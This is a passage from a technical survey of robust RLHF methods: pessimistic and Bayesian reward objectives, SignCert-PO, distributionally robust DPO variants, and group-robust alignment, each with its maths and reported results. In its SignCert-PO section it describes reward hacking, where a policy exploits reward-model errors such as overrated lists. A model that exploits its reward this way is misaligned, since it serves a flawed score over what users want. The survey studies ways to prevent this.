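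The first is a Bayesian reading. It treats $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that an answer with reward $r$ counts as a success, after shifting the rewards so that the largest is zero. Averaging over the uncertain reward gives the answer's overall chance of success, and the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$. Matching this to the standard solution gives an effective reward of

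$$\tilde r_{\text{Bayes}} = \beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

The second reading imagines an adversary who replaces the reward distribution $p$ with a worse one, $Q$, and pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them. The effective reward is the lowest value of $\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)$. The adversary's best choice is $Q^* \propto p\,e^{-r/\beta}$, and substituting it gives

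$$\tilde r_{\text{worst}} = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

Now let the reward follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Both formulas need the average of $e^{tr}$, with $t = 1/\beta$ in the first and $t=-1/\beta$ in the second. Completing the square in the exponent,

$$tr - \frac{(r-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \mu t + \frac{\sigma^2t^2}{2} - \frac{(r-\mu-\sigma^2t)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

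The last term is the exponent of another bell curve with the same variance, which integrates to one after normalization. This leaves $\mathbb{E}[e^{tr}] = e^{\mu t+\sigma^2t^2/2}$, and therefore

$$\tilde r_{\text{Bayes}} = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}, \qquad \tilde r_{\text{worst}} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

In the worst-case interpretation, the adversary lowers the mean by $\sigma^2/\beta$, and the KL penalty offsets half of that reduction. If we treat the possible errors of the two answers at the start of this section as two standard deviations and set $\beta=0.1$, the formulas rank the answers in opposite orders.

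| Answer | Mean | Standard deviation | Bayesian reading | Worst-case reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.35 | −0.15 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

The Bayesian reading rewards uncertainty because it treats $e^{r/\beta}$ as a probability of success, and the exponential gives more weight to a chance of high reward than to an equal chance of low reward. Averaging the KL-penalized objective over the possible rewards instead would leave $\mu$ with no variance term. A developer who wants protection against overoptimization has to choose the worst-case reading deliberately, because Bayesian reasoning about the reward does not lead to it.

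The worst-case formula also connects the aggregation rules for reward-model ensembles. It approaches the mean when $\beta$ is very large and the minimum when $\beta$ is very small, and the variance penalty is its Gaussian form with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. Using this value would avoid tuning $\lambda$ only if the variances were well calibrated. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, $\lambda$ would be 50. The variance estimated from a five-member ensemble has a typical relative error of about 71 percent even when the rewards are Gaussian, and multiplying that estimate by 50 could outweigh the mean. Hahami and colleagues allow $\beta$ in the worst-case formula to differ from the KL coefficient, but then it needs tuning.

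This work is theoretical and reports no policy training. If good data make the variance estimates small and accurate, the penalty nearly vanishes and does not reduce quality. If the estimates are too large for good but unfamiliar answers, training will needlessly steer the policy away from them.

### Discounting updates that could easily reverse

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study when reward errors harm training. They begin with Dr. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the policy generates a group of answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average score. The sign of the advantage determines whether the answer becomes more or less likely, so a reward error that changes the sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

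Their method asks how much the reward model would have to change before the sign flipped. The reward model's final layer turns the hidden state $h$ into the score $w^\top h + b$. With $\bar h$ for the group's average hidden state, the advantage of answer $j$ is $A_j = w^\top(h_j-\bar h)$. Changing $w$ by a vector of length $\tau$ can change this by at most $\tau\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert$, so the smallest change that can flip the sign has length

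$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}.$$

The algorithm then multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ sets the degree of caution. For example, if two answers both have an advantage of 0.6 but their hidden states lie at distances 2 and 10 from the average, their values of $\Delta_j$ are 0.3 and 0.06. With $\epsilon=0.1$ the multipliers are 0.67 and −0.67, so training makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. An answer farther from the average therefore needs a larger advantage to get the same multiplier.

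Ono and colleagues tested the method, SignCert-PO, against gold reward models. The table shows how often the gold model scored the policy's answer above a human-written one. The fourth column shows the best result from three other robust methods, including a variance-penalized ensemble.

| Task and policy | Before training | Dr. GRPO | Best other method | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
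| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

The gain is largest where ordinary training did badly, and small or absent where it did well. In the second row, SignCert-PO did no better than the algorithm it modifies. The researchers also chose every method's settings by win rate as judged by the gold model, which a developer without a gold model could not do.

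SignCert-PO still needs a large enough KL penalty. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO's weights. With a coefficient of 0.01, the weights raised the smallest policy's win rate from 21 to 60 percent. Ordinary training's peak gold reward was below SignCert-PO's final one, so stopping ordinary training early would not have closed the gap.

The calculation covers only changes to the final layer. In a check on the smallest model, $\Delta_j$ had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how well the sign survived random changes to the whole reward model. But a sign that is hard to flip can still be wrong. If a reward model has firmly learned to overrate lists, a list may have both a large advantage and a large $\Delta_j$, in which case the update will go ahead almost unchanged.

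The method adds negligible computing time and needs neither a second reward model nor the original preference data. It could hurt training when the reward model is accurate, because the algorithm sets $\epsilon$ so that a fixed share of the answers in every batch (40 percent in one set of experiments) receives a negative multiplier. Even a perfect reward model would therefore have many of its updates reversed, though these are the updates with the smallest $\Delta_j$, which may limit the harm. When Ono and colleagues increased the preference data from 116,000 pairs, the method's advantage over ordinary training shrank but did not become a disadvantage. Beyond about a million pairs, the reward model overfitted and both methods got worse.

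## Worst-case training over nearby data distributions

Pessimistic objectives protect a policy against errors in the reward. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) protects it against changes in the data. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the training distribution $P$. DRO minimizes the largest average loss over every distribution $Q$ within a chosen distance of $P$:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[L_\theta(z)\big].$$

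Here $z$ is a preference pair, $L_\theta(z)$ is the model's loss on it, and $D$ measures the distance between distributions. The ambiguity set contains every distribution within radius $\rho$ of the training distribution. Setting $\rho = 0$ gives ordinary training.

If the preference pairs seen in deployment follow a distribution inside the set, the model's average loss on them cannot exceed the worst-case average loss that training minimized. This guarantee covers the loss on preference pairs, not the answers the policy writes.

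### Which shifts an ambiguity set covers

The choice of distance matters as much as the radius. The KL and χ² divergences compare distributions through the ratio of their probabilities, and both are infinite if $Q$ contains an example that $P$ never produces. A KL or χ² set therefore covers changes in how often existing examples occur, but no new examples. For example, if the training prompts are all Reddit posts, the set excludes any distribution that contains hospital discharge letters.

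Reweighting can represent a change in the mix of users. In the earlier example, experienced programmers supplied 80 percent of the training pairs but later made up 30 percent of the users. An ambiguity set contains this shift only if its radius is at least 0.58 in KL divergence, 1.56 in χ² divergence, or 0.5 in total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. A change in users' tastes is harder to represent because most datasets contain each pair once, with one label. Reweighting can emphasize the pairs whose labels reflect a minority taste, but it cannot reverse a label.

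In principle, a total-variation set lets a share $\rho$ of the probability move anywhere, including to new prompts. A training program cannot compute the loss on prompts it does not have, so in practice training with this set also reweights existing examples.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Ambiguity sets based on it can contain new examples, as long as they are close to old ones. The developer has to define "close" for text, usually through embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. The developer can also assign a distance to reversing a preference label, which brings changed preferences into the set.

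When a method trains on a fixed dataset, none of these sets directly addresses the new answers the policy learns to write, because the worst case is always built from the recorded pairs or slight alterations of them.

### From a KL radius to exponential weights

Searching over all the distributions in a set sounds impossible, but for the KL divergence it reduces to finding one number. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, give a short derivation. Let example $i$ have probability $p_i$ in the training data and loss $L_i$. The adversary from the worst-case reading of an uncertain reward now chooses new probabilities $q_i$ to make the average loss as large as possible, and again pays a price, $\tau$, for each unit of KL divergence:

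$$\sum_i q_i L_i - \tau\Big(\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i} - \rho\Big).$$

At the maximum, $L_i - \tau\log(q_i/p_i)$ must be the same for every example, since otherwise the adversary could gain by moving probability from one example to another. Solving for $q_i$ gives

$$q_i = \frac{p_i\,e^{L_i/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{L_j/\tau}}.$$

Substituting these weights into the expression gives $\tau\log\sum_i p_i e^{L_i/\tau} + \tau\rho$, and the correct $\tau$ is the one that minimizes it. As the radius $\rho$ grows, this $\tau$ shrinks, and the weights go from nearly equal to concentrated on the examples with the highest losses.

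The χ² case is simpler. If $w_i = q_i/p_i$ and the losses have mean $\bar L$ and standard deviation $s$, the adversary raises the average loss by the mean of $(w_i-1)(L_i-\bar L)$, which is at most $s\sqrt{\rho}$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The worst-case loss is then $\bar L + s\sqrt{\rho}$, provided that this requires no negative weights. With total variation, the adversary moves a share $\rho$ of the probability from the examples with the lowest losses to the one with the highest.

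The table applies the three rules to four preference pairs. The rules' radii are on different scales, so the columns can be compared by the shape of the reweighting but not by its strength.

| Loss on the pair | Ordinary weight | KL, radius 0.33 | χ², radius 0.2 | Total variation, radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 9% | 15% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 12% | 18% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 16% | 23% | 25% |
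| 2.0 | 25% | 63% | 44% | 45% |
| Average loss | 0.75 | 1.40 | 1.08 | 1.13 |

All three rules raise the weight of the pair the model currently gets most wrong. This helps if the pair comes from an underrepresented group of users but hurts if an annotator clicked on the wrong answer.

### From a Wasserstein radius to a gradient penalty

With a Wasserstein set, the adversary moves the examples themselves. Suppose it shifts example $i$ by a vector $\delta_i$, and the average squared length of these shifts may not exceed $\rho^2$. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the example, a small shift raises the loss by about $g_i\cdot\delta_i$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again limits the total, and the worst-case loss is approximately

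$$\frac1n\sum_i L_i + \rho\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i \lVert g_i\rVert^2}.$$

For two examples whose gradients have lengths 1 and 7, the root mean square length is 5, so a radius of 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.5. The adversary shifts the second example seven times as far as the first because the loss is more sensitive to changes there. Training with this penalty favours a model whose loss changes little when its input changes slightly, much as the penalty on paraphrases does for reward models.

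The gradient has to be taken with respect to embeddings because text changes only in whole words. A shifted embedding may not correspond to any sentence a user could type, and an ordinary paraphrase may have an embedding far from that of the original.

### Making DPO robust

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) applies both ideas to the DPO loss. Its KLDPO method uses the exponential weights, and its WDPO method uses the gradient penalty. Both are approximations. In KLDPO, the developer sets $\tau$ directly instead of searching for it. WDPO relies on a theorem that covers only radii that shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of preference pairs. Such a radius suits sampling error, which also shrinks with more data. It is less well suited to a change in users or prompts, because collecting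 more pairs from the old distribution does not make that change smaller.

In their first experiment, a small GPT-2 model learned from preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, and the test preferences then moved gradually towards anger. DPO did best when the test matched the training and got worse as the preferences moved. The performance of KLDPO and WDPO barely changed, and both beat DPO under shift. This could reflect robustness, but a model that had simply learned less about fear would also decline less. The second experiment is harder to explain that way. It used 1-billion-parameter Llama models trained on pairs of qualities scored by a reward model, such as truthfulness and complexity. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five test qualities, three of which played no part in training.

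The largest differences came from a third experiment, which scored models on general tests after preference training. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, KLDPO scored 74 percent on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, compared with 55 percent for DPO, and 19 percent on mathematics, compared with 8 percent. With 8 billion parameters and $\tau=0.01$, KLDPO scored 75 percent on IFEval to DPO's 62, and 22 percent on mathematics to DPO's 3, but only 36 percent to DPO's 44 on a test of multi-step reasoning about stories. WDPO's gains over DPO at 3 billion parameters were smaller, and it scored lower on mathematics, at 6 percent to DPO's 8. The main comparison has no scores from before preference training, so KLDPO may have taught the models more than DPO did, or it may have damaged their existing skills less.

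The best 3-billion-parameter result used $\tau=0.005$. Under the published formula, a pair whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's then gets $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the weight. Once the losses have spread out, training depends almost entirely on the pair with the highest loss. The reweighted data is then far from the training distribution, so the theory of nearby distributions may not explain the result.

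### How results change with the radius

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, tested the widest range of radii. They focused mainly on changes in prompts and measured the distance between distributions by total variation. Their algorithm draws a small batch of examples, computes the worst-case weights within it, and takes an ordinary training step with those weights. This requires few changes to existing software, and they applied it to reward models, PPO and DPO.

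The table shows the percentage of test pairs that a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model ranked correctly after training on 400,000 preference pairs. A radius of 0 means ordinary training. The last two columns use prompts and answers from outside the training collection.

| Radius | Reward model, RewardBench | DPO, same collection | DPO, HHH-Alignment | DPO, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.3 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
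| 0.1 | 72.7 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.6 | 56.2 | 63.8 | 69.3 | 64.1 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

For reward models, the best radius gained 0.6 points on average, about the size of the standard error. Scores rose from 66.8 to 71.4 on reasoning but fell from 45.0 to 42.5 on hard chat questions. Larger radii made scores much worse and training erratic. At a radius of 1.0, the standard error over five runs was 8.7 points, compared with 0.4 for ordinary training, because the worst-case weighting at that radius puts all the weight on the hardest pair in each batch.

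With the same treatment, DPO's accuracy surprisingly rose steadily as the radius increased, even on test pairs from the training collection, where robustness should bring no benefit. This may be because ordinary DPO keeps widening the margins of pairs it already ranks correctly, which lowers the loss without improving accuracy, while the robust version focuses on pairs it ranks wrongly. Ordinary training may also have stopped too early. In either case, part of the gain on the shifted tests probably has little to do with distribution shift.

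At a radius of 0.1, robust PPO trained on 5,000 examples improved from 66.9 to 68.1 percent on HHH-Alignment and from 59.9 to 61.6 percent on MT-Bench. Larger radii gave no consistent benefit.

### What the theorems guarantee

Most of the guarantees apply to log-linear policies, in which

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto e^{\theta\cdot\psi(x,y)}.$$

The vector $\psi(x,y)$ lists $d$ features of the prompt $x$ and answer $y$. Training adjusts the feature weights $\theta$ and leaves the features fixed. For such policies, Xu and colleagues bound the distance between the weights learned from $n$ preference pairs and the weights that unlimited data would give. The bound shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$ for KLDPO and WDPO and to $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO, so halving it takes 16 times as many pairs for the robust methods and four times as many for DPO.

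The constants are also large. WDPO's bound excludes nothing until the dataset exceeds about 27 million pairs, assuming $\beta=0.1$, weight vectors of length at most 1, a 5 percent chance of failure and a coverage constant (a measure of how well the data vary along every feature) of 0.1. KLDPO's bound has an additional exponential factor.

Sahu and Wells (2025), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, found a gap in Xu and colleagues' proofs. Xu and colleagues showed that the measured worst-case loss is close to the true one for any weights chosen in advance, but then applied this result to weights that training had selected. Because training selects for low measured loss, it can pick weights that look good only by chance, so a valid proof has to bound the error for all possible weights at once. Sahu and Wells supplied that step, which makes the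 dependence on the number of features explicit. Under further technical conditions, they also proved that the squared error shrinks in proportion to $d/n$, and the same reasoning gives this rate for KLDPO and WDPO. The slower rate therefore came from the earlier method of proof, and robust training need not learn more slowly than DPO.

Their own method, DRO-REBEL, builds on an algorithm called REBEL. In round $t$, the current policy $\pi_t$ writes two answers to a prompt and a reward model scores both. With $\ell_t(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)-\log\pi_t(y \mid x)$, the loss is

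$$\Big(\frac{1}{\eta}\big[\ell_t(y_1)-\ell_t(y_2)\big]-\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. If the first answer scores two points higher and $\eta=0.5$, the new policy should raise its log-probability by 1 more than the second answer's. DRO-REBEL replaces the average of this loss with its worst case over a Wasserstein, KL or χ² set.

The squared loss has an advantage in the proofs because it curves equally everywhere. DPO's loss flattens out at large margins, so very different weights can have almost the same loss, and its bounds grow exponentially with the size of the weights. In practice, it may matter more that every round uses fresh answers from the current policy, which a fixed dataset cannot provide. But the scores still come from one reward model, so an error it makes consistently will enter every round. Sahu and Wells report that DRO-REBEL outperformed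 earlier robust and ordinary methods on the emotion task, the multi-quality task, and a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue.

All these theorems differ from practice in two ways. First, fine-tuning a language model changes its features as well as their weights, so the loss is no longer convex, as the proofs require. For general neural reward models, Mandal and colleagues expect only that training will reach a point where small changes stop helping, which need not be the best solution. Second, a large model can fit every training pair almost perfectly, which leaves all the losses close to zero. Reweighting them then achieves nothing, so it has an effect only if training stops before that point.

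The theorems are also limited to how closely training approaches the best policy for a given ambiguity set. They don't directly cover performance after a shift, and a developer still has to choose a set that contains the shift.

### When the hardest examples are bad examples

Exponential weights do not separate rare but valid preferences from mistakes. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for datasets that mix human-preferred answers with answers written by language models. In the paper's main setting, each prompt has the two answers from the original dataset and two from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

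Their method, DoRA, first trains small classifiers to recognize the preferred answers from the original dataset. If a classifier gives an answer probability $c$ of being one of these, the ratio $c/(1-c)$ estimates how much more common the answer is among preferred answers than among the others. DoRA limits these ratios, combines them into a calibration weight $h$ for each prompt and its answers, and minimizes

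$$\lambda\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{hL/\lambda}\big].$$

This is the KL worst case with the loss multiplied by $h$ and $\lambda$ as the temperature. Suppose a suspicious example has a loss of 3 and a typical one has a loss of 1. With $\lambda=1$ and no calibration, the suspicious example has 7.4 times as much influence on the training step, relative to the size of its gradient. If its calibration weight is 0.2 and the typical example's is 1, its influence falls to about an eighth of the typical example's.

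Zhu and colleagues tested the two parts separately with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral policy. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose the policy's answer over the dataset's preferred answer. DPO here is a version for ranked lists, and RRHF and LIRE are other losses for training on several answers at once.

| Task and loss | Ordinary | Worst-case only | Calibration only | DoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
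| Dialogue, DPO | 75.0% | 76.0% | 74.5% | 78.0% |
| Dialogue, RRHF | 76.5% | 77.0% | 80.5% | 79.8% |
| Dialogue, LIRE | 72.8% | 65.0% | 80.8% | 84.0% |
| Summaries, DPO | 53.3% | 54.0% | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| Summaries, RRHF | 70.0% | 52.8% | 48.3% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, LIRE | 82.5% | 70.0% | 78.3% | 81.0% |

Worst-case training alone never gained more than one point, and it lost between 8 and 17 points in three of the six cases. DoRA improved on ordinary training in five of the six. The results support the concern about bad examples, but no simple account fits them all, because each part of DoRA did great harm alone on RRHF summaries while the combination helped.

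The classifiers limit what DoRA can correct because they learn from the dataset's own labels. If annotators consistently preferred flattering answers, the calibration weights will favour them too. The method also assumes the preferred answers come from a single source. In UltraFeedback they come from many models, and there DoRA slightly lowered DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, although it raised LIRE's from 29.4 to 32.0 percent.

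### Dividing the uncertainty into parts

A single radius applies the same limit to every kind of shift. Two methods from 2026 use more specific sets of distributions, one for parts of an answer and the other for separate sources of shift.

Jin and colleagues' method, DRTO, extends a variant of PPO that rewards individual tokens as well as whole answers. It splits each answer into up to eight spans, preferably at tokens the policy gave a probability below 5 percent, since these often mark the start of a new reasoning step. It then computes the average PPO loss for each span and applies the KL or χ² worst case across all spans in a batch. This can give extra weight to a few difficult steps without giving it to the routine text around them.

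At the start of an update, a token's PPO loss is its advantage with the sign reversed, so the spans with the highest losses are those that turned out worse than expected. DRTO gives more weight to discouraging these spans than to reinforcing good ones. The reweighting is mild. A span one standard deviation worse than average gets about 32 percent more weight than an average one with the χ² radius of 0.1 used in the experiments, and about 15 percent more with the KL radius of 0.01.

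The χ² version raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 18.0 to 22.4 percent. The KL version raised a Qwen model's accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 37.8 to 40.5 percent. Each figure comes from one training run, and the gain on MATH-500 is 22 questions. The ambiguity set contains only reweighted spans of the policy's current answers, so the theory does not link it to the new languages and harder problems in the tests.

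TPO, Jian and Yang's method, has separate radii for groups, prompts and preferences. The group radius limits how far the proportions of the user groups may move. For prompts, TPO adds a small vector to the embeddings, chosen by a gradient step to raise the loss, and leaves the answers unchanged. Changing the prompts, labels or group proportions doesn't reduce how far the others may change, so TPO can solve for the worst cases one at a time.

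The worst case for preferences has an exact formula. Let the adversary reverse a label with probability at most $\rho_S$. With a DPO margin of $m$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$ for the recorded label and $\log(1+e^{m})$ for the reversed one, and the second exceeds the first by exactly $m$. Reversal therefore hurts only when the margin is positive, and the worst-case loss is

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + \rho_S\max(m,0).$$

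In ordinary DPO, widening the margin always lowers the loss. The penalized loss is smallest at $m=\log\big((1-\rho_S)/\rho_S\big)$ when the radius $\rho_S$ is below one half. This margin is 4.6 for a radius of 0.01 and 2.2 for a radius of 0.1. The penalty discourages extreme confidence in any one label, much as label smoothing does.

TPO's accuracy in ranking test pairs, averaged over four kinds of simulated shift, was 1.1 to 5.2 percentage points higher than DPO's, depending on which of four small models it trained. Most of TPO's extra computing time came from perturbing the prompts, which added about ten minutes to a training run, while the preference penalty added about one. TPO's guarantee depends on the size of the smallest group, so it may be weak for a large dataset with one tiny group.

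### Choosing the radius

Each of these methods needs a radius or a temperature, which developers set by trial or by hand. Jin and colleagues fixed theirs in advance, and Zhu and colleagues used $\lambda=1$ throughout. Jian and Yang chose TPO's radii by average accuracy on validation data with no shift. Developers can use such data to measure how much robustness reduces accuracy without shift, but not to determine how much robustness a future shift will require. A developer with labelled data from the new distribution could choose a suitable radius, but could also train on those data directly.

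KLDPO and DoRA set a temperature instead, so the radius varies during training. In the table of four pairs, a temperature of 1 corresponds to a KL radius of 0.33. If training halves all four losses, the same temperature corresponds to a radius of 0.08. The protection therefore weakens as the model fits its data, even if the expected shift is no smaller.

A radius large enough to cover a realistic shift may be too large for training. The change from 80 to 30 percent experienced programmers needs a total-variation radius of 0.5, but Mandal and colleagues' reward models had lost 11 points of accuracy at 0.4. A set that large contains the new mix of users and many other distributions, including some that concentrate on mislabelled pairs. Training optimizes for the worst of these distributions, which lowers average quality for the actual users.

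## Protecting groups and unusual preferences

One way to stop the adversary from concentrating on mislabelled pairs is to let it change only the proportions of whole groups, such as countries or professions. It can then double the weight of all beginners, but not of only the few whose labels are wrong. Worst-group training does this by minimizing the loss on whichever group the policy serves worst.

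### How pooled training fails a minority

Take the programmers from the earlier example again. Experienced programmers prefer bare code 80 percent of the time and beginners 10 percent, and the training pairs come from the two groups in a ratio of 80 to 20. Let $q=\sigma(m)$ be the probability of choosing bare code that a policy's DPO margin implies. If a share $p$ of a group's choices go to bare code, the group's average loss is

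$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q).$$

Pooled training sets $q$ to the overall share, 0.66. Worst-group training sets it to 0.5, because the two groups' losses are equal there and moving $q$ in either direction would raise one of them. The last row of the table shows a policy that is given the user's group and can use a different $q$ for each group.

| Training | Experienced | Beginners | Average, original mix | Average, 70% beginners |
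|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.55 | 1.01 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Worst-group | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Pooled, group known | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

Pooled training has a lower average loss than worst-group training until the mix of users changes. An average over groups cannot exceed the largest group loss, so worst-group training protects against every mix of the groups in the data. It does not protect a group missing from the data, or protect against changes within a group.

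In this example, the protection comes from favoring neither kind of answer, which serves nobody particularly well. Knowing the user's group helps far more than changing the objective.

### Group-robust preference optimization

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do both. They write the user's group into the prompt and then solve

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{\alpha}\ \sum_{g=1}^{K}\alpha_g\,L_g(\pi),$$

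where $L_g$ is the average DPO loss on group $g$ and the weights $\alpha_g$ are non-negative and add to one. The sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. The ambiguity set contains every mixture of the $K$ groups, so the developer has no group radius to choose, unlike with TPO.

The algorithm updates the weights and the policy in turn. At each step it draws a pair at random, which belongs to group $g$ with probability $N_g/N$, the group's share of the data. If the loss on the pair is $\ell$, the algorithm makes the replacement

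$$\alpha_g \leftarrow \alpha_g\,e^{\eta N\ell/N_g}$$

and rescales all the weights to add to one. It then takes a DPO step on the pair, multiplied by $\alpha_g N/N_g$. The factor $N/N_g$ makes up for drawing small groups less often, so a group gains weight because its loss is high and not because it is large.

If the two groups of programmers start with equal weights, their losses stay at the pooled values of 1.01 and 0.55, and $\eta=0.1$, the beginners' weight would typically reach about 61 percent after 10 steps and 91 percent after 50. In real training, the losses change because the policy responds to the new weights. For a policy that cannot see which group a programmer belongs to, the two sides balance when beginners have 43 percent of the weight, because that weight splits the reweighted choices evenly between the two kinds of answer.

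Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each option. They used 309 to 712 questions from each of Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The country's most popular option was the preferred answer, and a random other option was the rejected one. The policy was a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with IPO, a method related to DPO whose squared loss pulls each margin towards a fixed target. Across five random seeds, the group-robust version had a lower worst-group loss and higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary IPO, and it narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served countries. Ramesh and colleagues show these gains in graphs without stating their size. The model only had to pick the letter of an option, so the test gives little evidence about written answers.

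Training gave increasing weight to two countries on which the model initially performed worse. If the researchers numbered the countries in the order they list them, these were Egypt and Japan, which had more data than India and China. The worse initial performance would then have come from the pretrained model rather than a lack of preference pairs.

Simulations with two artificial groups support this distinction. When the groups differed only in size, weighting each pair by the inverse of its group's size did almost as well as the robust method. The robust method had a clear advantage when one group was also harder to learn. In some variants, however, robust IPO overfitted, achieving a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO but choosing worse answers.

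### A reward model for each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start from a proof that one reward model cannot represent groups with different preferences. A reward model trained on pooled data learns the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by their shares of the data. With two groups, the distance between this average and the preference of group $u$ is

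$$|\bar p-p_u| = (1-\eta_u)\,|p_{\text{other}}-p_u|,$$

where $\eta_u$ is the group's share. For the programmers this is $0.2\times0.7=0.14$ for the experienced majority and $0.8\times0.7=0.56$ for the beginners. More pairs from the same mix would not reduce either distance. Chakraborty and colleagues extend the argument to the parameters of the reward model and to the quality of the resulting policy, and in both cases the minimum loss grows as the group becomes smaller or more unusual. The result does not apply to a reward model that receives information about the user.

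Their method trains several reward models and needs no group labels, only a record of which annotator made which choices. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that makes their choices most probable, retrains each model on its annotators' pairs, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. For example, if an annotator chose bare code in seven comparisons out of ten, those choices are about 23,000 times as likely under the experienced programmers' preferences as under the beginners'. Each round of policy training then finds the group with the lowest average reward and takes a PPO step to raise that reward.

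In the main experiments, GPT-4 simulated 60 training annotators with two opposing sets of preferences, and the policy was a 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model. After four rounds, all the assignments were correct. The next table covers one of three pairs of preferences and shows how a single reward model fared as one group came to dominate the data. GPT-4 judged the win rates, which are against the starting model.

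| Method and group ratio | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

The fall in minority accuracy is strong evidence of the problem, since at 10:1 the reward model ranked the minority's pairs less accurately than chance. The evidence for the remedy is weaker. Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have trained the mixture on evenly divided annotators, so the first row is the fair comparison. MaxMin-RLHF beat that row for all six groups in the three datasets, by 0.8 to 8.0 points, but each win rate is based on only 50 test prompts and has a standard error of about 7 points.

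In a smaller experiment, 80 percent of users wanted positive film reviews and 20 percent wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced ones that were positive and short. This case was easier than that of the programmers, where helping one group hurts the other, because a review can be both positive and short.

The rule also requires comparing rewards across groups. However, each reward model's scores can include an arbitrary constant, and a large constant could keep a group from being identified as the worst off. The DPO loss has no such constant. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) avoids comparing rewards across groups by evaluating each answer relative to the rewards of its own preference group.

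### Small groups and missing labels

A separate reward model for a small group has few preference pairs to learn from. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of roughly 20 percent to bring the two groups close to parity in a film-review task. Their alternative trains one shared layer on everyone's pairs and gives each group only a small set of weights for combining that layer's outputs. If all groups value correct answers, the model can learn to recognize correctness from the majority's data and use this for the minority too.

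The table shows the minority's average score in two simulated tasks. A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on film reviews and about 0.42 on mathematics.

| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared layer | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
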